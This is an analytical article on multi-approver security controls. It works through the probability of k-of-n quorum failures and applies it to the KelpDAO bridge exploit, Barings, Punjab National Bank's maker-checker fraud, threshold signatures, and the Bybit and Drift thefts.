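KelpDAO decided to move rsETH to Chainlink's competing system. The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit* reports that Chainlink requires at least 16 independent operators to validate a transfer. Requiring 16 operators is probably far safer than requiring one, but how much safer depends on how independent they are.

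### The chance that an attacker can open the gate

Suppose that a gate has n approvers and opens if at least k of them approve. Suppose also that an attacker has the same probability p of compromising each approver, and that success against one makes success against another neither more nor less likely. The chance of compromising exactly i approvers is C(n,i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i). Here p^i is the chance of succeeding against a particular group of i approvers, (1−p)^(n−i) is the chance of failing against all the others, and C(n,i) is the number of different groups of i that one can choose from n. The attacker needs k or more, so the chance of opening the gate is the sum of these terms from k to n:

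P = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n,i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i)

In a 2-of-3 gate with p = 5%, an attacker can compromise exactly two approvers in three ways, with a combined probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%. The chance of compromising all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The total risk is 0.725%, about a seventh of the 5% risk with a single approver.

The table also shows the probability that enough approvers are available to open the gate for a legitimate request, if each is reachable 90% of the time. The 5% and 90% figures are illustrative and do not come from data on real approvers.

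| Rule | Chance that an attacker can open the gate | Chance that enough approvers are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 90% |
| 1-of-3 | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 97.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |

Adding people who can each approve alone raises the risk. With three such people, the risk is 14.3%, nearly three times the risk with one, because the attacker can choose whichever is easiest to deceive or rob. The same applies to an Intune approver group once an attacker can file requests, and with ten members the attacker's chance of success rises to 40%.

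A quorum protects best when its members are hard to compromise. If each approver has an independent 20% chance of being compromised, a 2-of-3 gate fails with probability 10.4%, which only cuts the risk of a single approver roughly in half. At 50% the two gates are equally risky, and above that the quorum is worse, so adding approvers doesn't make up for approvers who don't check what they sign.

### The price in availability

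The same formula gives the availability figures, with the chance of reaching each approver in place of p. Requiring two out of two approvers cuts the attacker's chance of success to a twentieth of what it is with one, but the gate then fails to open for 19% of legitimate requests. With a third approver in reserve (2-of-3), the failure rate drops to 2.8%, while the attacker's chance roughly triples from a very low level. In this example 3-of-5 is better than 2-of-3 on both counts, but it requires finding and training five competent approvers.

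These figures also assume that approvers are absent independently of each other. People in the same office tend to be away on the same public holidays, so a human quorum is likely to be hardest to assemble on the days an attacker would choose.

LayerZero's new minimum of three out of three has no spare verifier, so a message fails if any one is unreachable. If each verifier were reachable only 90% of the time, messages would get through 73% of the time. If each were reachable 99.9% of the time, messages would get through 99.7% of the time with three out of three and 99.5% with five out of five. Automated services should be reachable much more often than people, so requiring every approver to agree is much more practical for automated verifiers than for a group of managers.

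The theft exploited a design that favored availability. When the outside servers stopped responding, LayerZero's verifier kept signing based on the data sources it could still reach. Had it stopped signing, the flood of traffic would have interrupted the bridge without releasing any tokens. Knocking a server offline is usually much easier than taking control of it, so a quorum should not lower its threshold when members are unreachable. A two-of-three rule should still require two approvals when one approver is offline.

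Ahmadvand and colleagues rate bridges on a scale that applies similar reasoning. They give the top mark of 5 to a verifier that reads from at least three suppliers, requires a quorum of them to agree on the content of each message, and does not sign if the check fails. A verifier that silently falls back on another supplier gets a 2.

Stopping a bridge should require fewer approvals than releasing money, because a false stop does much less harm than a false release. KelpDAO's pause was useful because it came quickly. In the example above, if any one of three people can stop the bridge, at least one will be reachable 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who compromises any one of them can freeze everyone's funds. Ahmadvand and colleagues prefer to require at least two people from a larger group, and advise operators to keep the keys that stop a bridge separate from those that move its assets.

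### Failures that approvers share

The calculations so far assume that the attacker has to compromise each approver separately. But in a common-cause failure, the attacker can compromise several at once through something they share, such as a login service, a data supplier, a flaw in a program they all run, or a manager who can give orders to all of them.

As a simple model, suppose the attacker gets all the approvers together with probability c, and otherwise succeeds with probability P, given by the earlier formula. The attacker's overall chance is then c + (1−c)P. With an illustrative c of 1%, the risk rises from 0.73% to 1.7% for a 2-of-3 gate and from 0.12% to 1.1% for a 3-of-5 gate.

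Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 cuts the risk to about a sixth when the approvers are independent, but only to about two-thirds with the common cause. Adding more approvers cannot bring it below 1%. Halving the probability of the common cause to 0.5% would reduce the 3-of-5 risk to 0.6%. Once a gate has a reasonable quorum, making the existing approvers more independent may therefore reduce the risk more than adding new ones.

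KelpDAO had only one verifier, LayerZero's own. LayerZero explains that this verifier consists of a committee of signing servers, and that the smart contract checks for a quorum of their signatures. But the servers all relied on the same data sources, so once the attackers controlled what those sources returned, a stricter quorum within the committee would have made no difference.

Large quorums can also lack independence. Ronin, another bridge, required five signatures out of nine, and the attackers obtained five of the keys. If each key had a 5% chance of theft and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing at least five would have been about 1 in 30,000. The keys may have been much easier to steal than that, or stealing one may have made it easier to steal others. At Multichain, one party controlled the whole signing system and could move the funds alone, so that party was a single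 approver regardless of the signing rule.

Ahmadvand and colleagues count 11 hacks in which attackers obtained enough signing keys to approve a release, with reported losses of $1.095 billion. Among their categories, only bugs in the code led to larger losses. In another seven hacks, including KelpDAO's, attackers fed the signers a forged event. Those losses came to $318 million, most of it from KelpDAO. The catalog covers only hacked bridges, so it cannot provide a realistic value for p or c. It does show that attackers have repeatedly defeated quorums, which would look very unlikely from the calculation that assumes independence alone.

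### One approver already on the attacker's side

The formula also assumes that every approver is honest unless compromised. If one approver is an insider who will approve anything, a 2-of-3 gate fails when the attacker compromises at least one of the other two, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. That is nearly twice the risk of relying on a single honest approver. A 3-of-5 gate with one such insider fails when the attacker compromises at least two of the other four, which has a probability of 1.4%.

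A company that worries mainly about insiders therefore has a good reason to prefer 3-of-5 to 2-of-3, even if both look safe enough against outsiders. With 2-of-2, the risk is 5%, because only one honest approver is left to block the insider.

A dishonest approver can also do harm by refusing. In a 2-of-2 gate, one refusal blocks every request. If one approver refuses and the others are each reachable 90% of the time, a 2-of-3 gate still works 81% of the time and a 3-of-5 gate about 95%. Requiring everyone to agree may therefore let any one approver extort the company by blocking its transfers.

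The KelpDAO attackers could make LayerZero's verifier sign what they wanted, much as if they had an insider. No other verifier's approval was required, so this was enough to pass the gate. On the illustrative numbers, requiring a second verifier that shared nothing with LayerZero's would have cut their chance of success from 100% to 5%. The real figure might well have been higher, since the attackers had already spent six weeks on the operation.

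### Limiting the loss when the quorum fails

Some risk always remains, so the amount an attacker can take also matters. Ahmadvand and colleagues propose an emergency stop and a rate limit, which restricts how much can leave a bridge in a given period. If C₀ is the amount that can leave immediately, r the rate at which the allowance refills and Δ the time until someone stops the bridge, the loss cannot exceed C₀ + rΔ. With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, and a stop after one hour, the maximum loss is about $1.04 million. Their model gives this figure for KelpDAO, which lost $292 million.

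A limit that small would be hard to keep on a bridge that held over $1 billion, because customers with large transfers would have to wait. The study rates a limit of 5% of a bridge's reserves per day highest, which for KelpDAO would have allowed a loss of up to about $54 million. The principle is still sound, as it was for the cut-off for bulk wipes that McMurry proposed for Intune, but it fails if the attacker can also raise the limit.

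### Which shared sources would have undone a second verifier

LayerZero argues that a second independent verifier would have forced the attackers to compromise both at the same time. OpenZeppelin goes further, saying that adding one from a company such as Google Cloud or Polyhedra would have made the attack ineffective. OpenZeppelin is probably right about the attack as LayerZero describes it. A verifier that read Unichain from its own servers would have found no deposit there, and without its signature the bridge would not have released the rsETH.

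The altered servers would have been the most dangerous thing for two verifiers to share. In its April statement, LayerZero wrote that these servers returned the forged data only to its own verifier and correct data to every other address. A second verifier that read from them might therefore have received correct data at first, but the attackers controlled the servers and could presumably have sent it forged data too.

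A shared administrator would have been nearly as bad. The two altered servers ran in separate clusters in different regions, which would protect against a power failure or local fault but did not stop attackers who could reach both with one developer's sessions. If LayerZero Labs had run a second verifier on separate servers in the same cloud environment, the attackers could probably have altered those too.

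Two verifiers sharing only the outside supplier would have mattered less, at least in this attack. The flood of traffic would have cut them both off from it. If the second verifier had then stopped signing, the forged message would have failed. If it had switched to its own servers, the attackers would have needed to alter those too. A shared supplier is much more dangerous if attackers take control of it, because they can then send every verifier the same false answer.

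The risk from shared software is harder to judge. In its June update, LayerZero wrote that all verifiers that use its service for submitting signatures run variants of the same program, so one flaw might affect many of them. The attackers did not need a flaw in that program, but the way a program responds when its data sources become unavailable can also be a shared weakness. LayerZero is writing a second version in another programming language and plans to require both versions to approve before its own verifier signs. This would help against a bug in one version, but not if both read from the same compromised servers.

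KelpDAO could not have settled these questions from the blockchain alone. A bridge's settings show which verifiers must sign, and Ahmadvand and colleagues warn that distinct addresses do not establish independence. They look for four things that verifiers might share:

- the organization that runs them
- the account that hosts their infrastructure
- the upstream provider
- the software that reads the sending chain

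Anyone choosing a second verifier has to ask its operator about these, and about what the verifier does when its sources return conflicting data or stop responding. OpenZeppelin passes on advice from SEAL 911, an emergency response group for cryptocurrency thefts, to compare responses from several independent sources and treat any mismatch as a possible attack.

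## Bank fraud by insiders under single and dual control

Unlike the KelpDAO thieves, who had to deceive a verifier from outside, a bank insider may already have the authority to approve a transaction, or enough authority to decide what the approver sees. At Barings, a British merchant bank that collapsed in February 1995, one man ran both a trading desk in Singapore and the office that settled its trades. At Punjab National Bank (PNB), an Indian bank that disclosed a large fraud in 2018, unauthorized guarantees went out even though each payment message formally needed two members of staff.

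### Barings: a trader in charge of his own records

Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore in 1992. He dealt mainly in futures linked to Japanese shares and government bonds. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Barings allowed him to carry out clients' orders and to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on the cheaper one and selling the same amount on the other. Such trades carry little risk because a loss on one exchange is roughly matched by a gain on the other. Leeson instead made large one-sided bets and lost money almost from the start.

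At trading firms, the front office normally makes the trades, while the back office confirms them with the other party, releases payments and keeps the records. The back office is a check on the traders, even though it doesn't approve trades in advance. Leeson ran both offices, and from July 1992 he hid his losses in account 88888, nominally an error account. According to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the official inquiry, he had a systems consultant remove the account from the daily reports to London.

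He also turned losses into reported profits by trading between Barings' own accounts. On 20 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 6,984 contracts from the account for his authorized trades. The price on the exchange was 18,950, but the average price in the firm's books was 19,019. At 500 yen per point per contract, the difference moved about 240 million yen from the hidden account to the visible one. Similar entries on three more days brought the total to 2,245 million yen within a week. To produce such entries, Leeson told the settlement staff, who worked for him, to split up the trades and change the prices.

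| Period | Result reported to London | Actual result | Hidden loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million profit | £21 million loss | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million profit | £185 million loss | £208 million |
| 1995, until the collapse | £18.6 million profit | £619 million loss | £827 million |

Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

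Leeson could falsify the records in Singapore, but he needed other people to fund his losses, and most of the money came from London. The Bank of England's inquiry was published in July 1995 as the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), which Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarized for Parliament the same day. According to Hansard (1995), London sent the money "with no independent check on the validity of the requests" and did not try to match the requests to any known trading position. Managers generally believed that they were lending to clients, but did not ask why these clients had apparently borrowed more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million.

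The transfer of funds from London was in effect a second approval gate, in another country and outside Leeson's control, but the people there approved the requests blindly. Clarke said that if they had looked for information to support the requests, they should have discovered that what Singapore was sending them was meaningless. Some information about account 88888 was available in London, but nobody analyzed it.

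The Board could not establish Leeson's motives or whether he acted alone, partly because of legal obstacles to getting documents from Singapore. His solicitors called its conclusions inaccurate in various respects, without giving details. These gaps matter much less for judging the controls than for judging Leeson, since nobody disputes that he ran both the front and back offices.

### The audit warning

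In March 1992 James Bax, Barings' most senior executive in Singapore, warned London that the firm was in danger of creating a structure that would "prove to be disastrous", according to *The Role of the Regulators in the Collapse of Barings*. In August 1994 the firm's internal auditors judged the individual controls in Singapore satisfactory, but saw a "significant general risk" that Leeson could override them, because he could both start a transaction and arrange its settlement.

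The auditors were right to separate the two judgments. A firm may have sound procedures for confirming trades, reconciling its bank accounts and signing checks, but all three are worthless if the trader is in charge of them. Auditors who review each procedure separately will miss this unless they also check who performs it.

The auditors recommended that Leeson stop supervising the back-office staff, signing checks, and signing off the reconciliations with the Singapore exchange and with the banks. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would give up these duties immediately, but Leeson never did. The Independent's *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director* quotes Jones as telling a court that he had been too busy, because the chief executive had told him to prioritize problems in New York.

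The auditors also worried about losing Leeson, their apparent star. According to The Independent, they wrote that losing him to a competitor would speed the erosion of the Singapore firm's profits. They acknowledged that the back office lacked experienced senior staff and asked for a suitably experienced person to run it. Senior managers replied that there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager, and the largest gap in Barings's controls stayed open.

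Acting on the audit would probably have saved the bank. At the end of 1994 the hidden loss was £208 million, and the group had capital of about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought that discovering the loss then might have prevented the collapse. Three-quarters of the eventual £827 million loss came in the next two months. According to The Independent's report of Jones's testimony, the audit was completed in November rather than August, but that still left several weeks before the end of the year.

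A second approver for every trade would hardly have been practical on a trading floor, where prices change within seconds. An independent head of the back office could have stopped the fraud without approving trades, by asking why the staff were changing prices. Anyone who reconciled the books with the Singapore exchange could also have found account 88888, which the exchange's system listed as a Barings client account.

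### Maker-checker, step by step

Payments and guarantees usually allow more time, and banks commonly require dual authorization for them through a procedure called maker-checker. For example, an importer might ask its bank to guarantee a $5 million loan from another bank.

1. The maker, often a clerk, enters the amount, the beneficiary and the expiry date. The software saves the message but does not send it.
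2. The checker opens the message under a different login and compares it with the importer's application, credit limit and collateral.
3. If everything agrees, the checker approves the message. The software confirms that the two logins differ and that the checker may approve this amount.
4. The software sends the message, and the other bank lends the money because it trusts the guarantee.
5. Later, someone who was neither maker nor checker compares the messages sent with the guarantees in the bank's ledger.

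As in Intune, the requester counts as one of the two parties, so only one other person reviews the request. The protection comes almost entirely from the comparison in the second step. A checker who approves without looking at the importer's papers may catch a typing error, but will not catch a guarantee for a customer without collateral.

If one person holds both logins, maker-checker becomes a single-approver gate, because the software, like Intune, checks accounts rather than people. Staff may share logins for ordinary reasons. For example, a checker going to lunch may lend a password so work can continue. A dishonest maker can use that password later, and the log will then show two names, making the honest colleague look like an accomplice. A hardware key helps against a memorized or stolen password, but a checker can lend a key too.

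The gate also has only one real approver if the checker is the maker's subordinate. A clerk whose manager enters a message and asks for quick approval can block it only by refusing the person who decides their pay and promotion. Reversing the roles doesn't help, because a dishonest manager can tell the clerk what to enter and then approve it as checker. Either way, two people use their own logins and the bank can show an auditor that it followed the procedure, but one person makes the decision. Leeson's settlement staff were in a similar position when he told them to change the prices.

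### The guarantees at Punjab National Bank

The guarantees at PNB were letters of undertaking, in which a bank promises to repay credit that another bank gives its customer. According to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), the jeweler Nirav Modi and his uncle Mehul Choksi allegedly colluded with PNB officials to obtain fraudulent letters and used them to get credit from overseas branches of Indian banks without proper collateral. The officials sent the letters through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to instruct each other, and bypassed PNB's core banking system, which holds its accounts.

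A guarantee recorded in the core system would normally appear as a liability of the bank and count against the customer's credit limit. A guarantee that exists only as a SWIFT message does neither, but the receiving bank sees a genuine message from PNB and has no obvious reason to doubt it. The overseas branches were therefore in much the same position as KelpDAO's bridge, which correctly confirmed the signature on a false message.

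The missing control was a reconciliation of outgoing SWIFT messages with entries in the core system, the fifth step in the example. A program could do this every evening by checking each guarantee sent that day for a matching liability. It would have flagged the first unauthorized letter as an exception, however many officials had approved it. The officials could have defeated this check only by creating a matching entry in the core system or by controlling the person who reviewed the exceptions.

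It is less certain how the letters got past the maker and the checker. British prosecutors, acting for India in the extradition case, argued that several PNB employees had conspired with Modi, according to The Hitavada's *Nirav to be extradited to India* (2021). If the maker and checker of a letter were both conspirators, neither needed the other's password. But a conspirator could also have used an honest colleague's login, so the prosecution's argument does not settle whether staff shared credentials. Stricter logins would help against a borrowed password but would not stop two willing conspirators.

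The criminal case against Modi also remains unproven. JURIST's *UK home secretary approves extradition of billionaire jeweler accused of defrauding bank* (2021) reports that in February 2021 a London court found enough evidence for a court to convict him of conspiracy to defraud PNB, but it did not decide whether he was guilty. The High Court's *Modi v Government of India* (2022) describes a fraud on the bank that caused losses equivalent to more than £700 million. 3 Raymond Buildings' *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026) reports that in March 2026 judges rejected his latest attempt to reopen the appeal.

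The ICC puts the total fraud at $1.6 billion, and The Hitavada puts it at nearly $2 billion. These higher estimates may include letters for Choksi's companies, which would explain much of the difference.

### How often fraudsters collude

Dual authorization assumes that a dishonest employee will struggle to find a second one. The best-known figures on this are in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). ACFE asked fraud investigators to describe the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in which someone defrauded their own employer. It received 10,276 responses and used 2,402 of them.

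| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million |

Almost half of the cases, 49%, had at least two perpetrators, but not all of these cases count against dual authorization, because a perpetrator need not be an employee. Other employees made up 48% of the additional participants, vendors 29% and customers 11%. If these shares hold across cases, roughly a quarter of all the frauds involved more than one employee. Those employees were not necessarily a maker and a checker, and may have been, for example, two warehouse workers who stole stock together.

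The median loss with three or more perpetrators was almost six times the loss with one. ACFE suggests that this is partly because people who work together can get around more controls. This is plausible, but large frauds may also require more people, for example to supply false invoices and move the money. Seniority may matter too. The median loss was $475,000 in frauds by owners and executives and $52,000 in frauds by ordinary employees, and an executive can more easily order others to take part. The ranges in the table also overlap considerably. A quarter of lone perpetrators caused losses of $250,000 or more, which is twice the median loss with two perpetrators.

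None of this shows how often dual authorization fails. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many fraudulent requests reached a second approver and how many of those the approver stopped. ACFE counted only frauds that succeeded well enough to lead to an investigation. The investigation also had to be finished and the perpetrator identified with reasonable certainty, so frauds that nobody noticed or solved were excluded. ACFE asked each investigator for their largest case, which probably overrepresented frauds with several perpetrators, since those tend to cost more. Dual authorization is also not one of the 18 controls whose presence ACFE compared.

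The share of collusion among detected frauds can rise as the control improves. Suppose that lone employees attempt 1,000 frauds at banks with maker-checker, and colluding pairs attempt 20. If checkers stop 99% of the lone attempts and none of the pairs, 10 lone frauds and 20 collusive ones succeed. Two-thirds of the successful frauds then involve collusion, although the checkers stopped 97% of all attempts. If careless checkers stopped only half of the lone attempts, 500 would succeed, and the share of collusion would fall to about 4%. An investigator who saw only the successful frauds might conclude that the careless banks had less collusion.

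The survey is more useful as evidence that collusion is common enough to plan for. It also suggests that many organizations have a simpler problem than collusion, since the investigators blamed a lack of internal controls for 33% of the frauds and the override of existing controls for another 19%.

### Choosing and moving the checkers

A bank cannot know which of its employees will collude, but it can try to make it harder for a maker and a checker to form a reliable partnership. The most basic measure is to choose checkers from a different reporting line, so that the maker has no say over their pay, promotion or workload. This would have helped with Leeson's settlement staff, but the bank also has to make clear who is responsible for the checks. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Leeson nominally reported to several managers through different lines, but none of them took responsibility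 for overseeing him.

A checker from outside the maker's department may not understand the maker's work well. London's managers did not depend on Leeson for their jobs, but they had only a superficial knowledge of his trades and had reason to welcome his reported profits. Checkers from another department need enough training to recognize a suspicious request, and preferably bonuses that do not rise with the profits of the business they check.

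Rotation moves people between jobs after a set time, so a maker who has recruited a checker eventually has to recruit another. It works best against frauds that need constant upkeep, such as a false account that someone has to keep out of the reports every day. It does little against a single large payment, which two conspirators can approve before either is moved. Rotation also takes people away from work they know well, and a small branch may have only two people who know how to check a guarantee.

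Compulsory leave is a short rotation in which the employee must stay away for a continuous period while somebody else does their work and opens their mail. The Barings case gives some reason to think this works. According to The Independent, the official Singapore report noted that management had overlooked account 88888 for years but found it within hours of Leeson's disappearance. But by then the losses were enormous and everybody was looking. A stand-in during a quiet week in 1993 might have taken longer to find the account, or left an odd entry for Leeson to explain when he came back.

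ACFE treats rotation and compulsory leave as one control. In its survey, 27% of organizations had it when the fraud took place. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 in organizations without it, and the median fraud lasted 8 months rather than 12. These differences do not show how much rotation or leave contributed, because organizations with at least 100 employees were more likely than smaller ones to have the control (32% against 8%) and also much more likely to have the other controls in the survey. Surprise audits were associated with a similar reduction in losses, and may suit a small branch better because they don't require a second person who can do the job.

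Leave can also make fraud easier. If the absent checker is the only one with a suitable login, colleagues will be tempted to borrow it, and the maker may end up with both passwords. The bank should give each deputy their own account in advance and suspend the absent employee's access, so that colleagues can't use the login and the employee can't continue a fraud from home. The choice of deputy matters too, because an accomplice who covers for the employee won't report the fraud.

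A dishonest maker who can choose the checker can send every false request to an accomplice. If the software instead assigns each request separately and at random among m eligible checkers, a single accomplice gets a particular request with probability 1/m and all of r requests with probability (1/m)^r. With ten checkers, that is 10% for one request and 1% for two. Random assignment is therefore a strong deterrent to a fraud that needs many guarantees, provided that the honest checkers recognize a false one.

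Honest checkers may miss false requests. If each request goes to a random checker from a pool of m, one of whom colludes, and an honest checker notices a false request with probability q, the chance that a single false request gets through is 1/m + (1 − 1/m)(1 − q). With ten checkers and q at 50%, the chance is 55%, of which 45 percentage points are due to inattention and 10 to collusion. Adding more checkers would barely help, while raising q to 90% would cut the chance to 19%.

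If a rejected request disappears, the maker can also resubmit it until the software picks the accomplice. Even if honest checkers reject every false request, the chance of reaching the accomplice within seven attempts is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The software should therefore keep the rejection attached to the request and send any resubmitted version back to the checker who rejected it. Someone outside the maker's reporting line should see repeated rejections.

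The maker can also wait until few checkers are on duty. If only two of the ten checkers on the list are working on a Friday evening and one of them is the accomplice, the draw has a 50% chance of picking the accomplice. For large amounts, the bank can hold the request until enough checkers are on duty to make that unlikely.

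## The Bybit and Drift thefts, in which a quorum approved

When a bank requires a maker and a checker for each payment, its software counts the approvals, so an administrator of that software can lower the required number, add a false checker or send the payment without a checker's approval. A stricter method uses cryptography to make an instruction invalid unless k approvers have signed it. The cryptocurrency exchanges Bybit and Drift used this method. Thieves still took about $1.5 billion from Bybit in February 2025 and about $295 million from Drift in April 2026, each time with enough valid signatures from the approvers' own keys.

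### Two ways to enforce a quorum

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature is valid only for that exact message, so changing a single character makes the check fail.

In a multisignature scheme, the system that carries out the action keeps a list of n public keys and acts only if at least k of them match valid signatures on the same instruction. On a blockchain, a smart contract can do this check, and no single administrator can skip it because many computers run the contract.

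In a threshold signature, the approvers hold shares of one private key, and any k of them can jointly produce one signature. This builds on Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which describes a company that signs its checks digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to cooperate on every check is safe but inconvenient. Shamir's method lets the company set the required number of executives anywhere in between.

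To share a secret number s among n people so that any k of them can recover it, the company picks a random polynomial f of degree k−1 with f(0) = s, and gives person i the value f(i). For k = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. If the secret is 5 and the line is f(x) = 5 + 3x, the first three people receive 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line, and so the secret, which is its value at zero. Someone with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because a line can run from that point to any possible secret. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes every secret equally likely to someone with too few shares.

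A group of k people recovers the secret by adding up their shares with suitable weights:

s = Σ λᵢ f(i), where λᵢ is the product of j/(j−i) over all the other members j of the group

For the first two people the weights are 2 and −1, and 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

Recovering a signing key like this creates a new weak point, since whoever runs the machine that combines the shares could copy the whole key. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a method that avoids this. Each signer uses their key share sᵢ to compute a share of the signature:

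zᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ sᵢ c

Here rᵢ is a secret value that the signer builds from fresh random numbers and uses only once. The number c depends on the message, the group's public key and public data about the signers' random numbers. The weighted key shares add up to s, so the signature shares add up to r + sc, where r is the sum of the rᵢ. This is a valid signature under the whole key, although nobody assembled that key. A different message gives a different c, so nobody can reuse the shares for another instruction.

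A coordinator, usually a server, passes messages between the signers. According to Connolly and colleagues, an attacker who controls the coordinator and up to k−1 signers cannot forge a signature. The coordinator can still refuse to work, and one signer can spoil an attempt by sending a malformed signature share. The guarantee assumes that someone created and distributed the key shares securely. A dealer who created them and secretly kept the full key could sign alone.

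The two methods of enforcement block different attackers, assuming a quorum of at least two:

| Attacker | Does counting in software block the attack? | Does requiring k signatures block it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with one approver's login or key | Yes | Yes |
| An administrator of the approval server who changes the count | No | Yes |
| Someone who deceives k approvers | No | No |
| k approvers who collude | No | No |

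The second row assumes that the system carrying out the action checks the signatures itself. For device wipes, each laptop would have to check for k signatures before erasing its files. If only Intune's server checked them, someone who controlled the server could send the wipe command without any signatures.

An auditor can tell from a multisignature which keys signed, but a threshold signature looks the same whichever k people took part, so the company needs a separate record of who they were. When members leave, a multisignature contract can stop accepting their keys. With a threshold key, k former members who kept their shares can still sign together unless the company moves to a new key.

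### Bybit

Bybit kept some of its customers' Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a cold wallet, whose signing keys stay off the internet. The wallet was a multisignature contract that the signers managed through a website run by another company, Safe. At least three signers had to approve a transaction, according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*.

On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what appeared to be a routine internal transfer. The website showed them the intended destination, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, but NCC Group found that they had signed an instruction that gave the attackers control of the wallet's smart contract. This gave the attackers the whole wallet, rather than the single transfer they would have received by using a false destination.

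The attackers took over a Safe developer's computer and then altered Safe's website, according to the interim report by the investigators Sygnia, as covered in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). The altered code targeted only Bybit's wallets, so Safe's other customers had no reason to notice anything wrong. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that someone removed the code within two minutes of the theft. DL News, a cryptocurrency news site, noted that nobody yet knew when or how the attackers had got into the developer's computer.

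The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss more precisely at $1.46 billion and notes that major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

Bybit emphasized that neither Sygnia nor a second firm, Verichains, had found any compromise of Bybit's infrastructure. Bybit had hired both firms and had an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is credible, though, because Safe, which had the opposite interest, also traced the attack to a compromised machine of its own, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*. Bybit's approval process still failed, even though its own computers were sound, because its signers relied on Safe's website to see what they were approving.

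### Why more signers would not have helped

Bybit's quorum worked as designed. The contract required several signatures, received them and carried out the instruction that the signers had signed. Threshold signatures would have made no difference, because the signers would have contributed their shares to the same false instruction and the cryptography does not check whether an instruction is the one the signers intended. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate each message, so that they do not act as "signing oracles for arbitrary messages".

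Suppose each signer independently checks the instruction with probability v, using some means that the attackers don't control, and that a signer who checks always notices the fraud and stops the transaction. If k signers must approve, the theft succeeds only if all k skip the check, which has probability (1−v)^k.

If everyone relies on the same website, v is zero and the theft succeeds whether k is 3 or 30. This is a common-cause failure, as with the data sources that KelpDAO's verifier used. If each signer has a 10% chance of checking elsewhere, the theft gets past three signers 73% of the time and past six 53% of the time. With three signers and v raised to 50%, it succeeds only 12.5% of the time. Giving existing signers a reliable second view of the transaction is therefore likely to help much more than adding signers who use the same website.

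The calculation also assumes that one signer who becomes suspicious can stop the transaction. The refusal therefore has to stay attached to the request, as with a rejected bank guarantee. Otherwise the attackers can wait for another authorized signer who doesn't check.

### Drift

Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain that specializes in perpetual futures, which have no expiry date. Its Security Council had five members and held administrative powers over the exchange. Any two members could approve an action, and no time lock delayed its execution, according to the blockchain security companies BlockSec and QuillAudits.

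In a preliminary account, Drift (2026) traced the attack to a conference in the fall of 2025, where people posing as a trading firm approached its contributors. Over the next six months, they met contributors in person at conferences in several countries, discussed trading strategies and deposited more than $1 million of their own money with the exchange. They also shared software, as trading partners often do. Drift suspects they compromised one contributor through a code repository and another through a supposed wallet app.

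The attackers then obtained two council members' signatures in advance. A signed transaction on Solana normally expires after about 90 seconds, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid until someone changes a number stored in a special account. According to Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit*, four such accounts were created on 23 March, two belonging to the attackers and two associated with compromised council members.

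On 1 April the attackers used the stored approvals. Blockchain records that QuillAudits examines show the first approval at 16:05:18 UTC. The second approval followed one second later, in the same transaction that gave the attackers administrative control. They then made the exchange accept a nearly worthless token of their own as collateral, inflated the token's price and loosened the limits on withdrawals. Drift later listed $295.7 million in stolen assets.

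The available accounts do not establish how the attackers got the two signatures. BlockSec suggests phishing or misleading signing requests, and Range also thinks someone probably misrepresented what the members were approving. But if the attackers controlled a member's computer, they might have changed what it displayed or used the key without the member's knowledge. A better display helps an honest member who was given a false description, but if malware can sign by itself, the company needs to keep the key on a separate device that requires the member to press a button.

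It is also unclear which group was responsible, although the evidence points to North Korea. In April, Drift attributed the theft with medium-high confidence to UNC4736, a North Korean group. Drift (2026) reported in June that the security company Mandiant had conclusively attributed it to another North Korean group, UNC6862.

### The choice of two out of five

Shamir recommended requiring k shares out of n = 2k − 1, or three out of five. The group can then still sign after losing two shares, but a thief with two shares cannot. A two-of-five rule tolerates the loss of three keys but the theft of only one.

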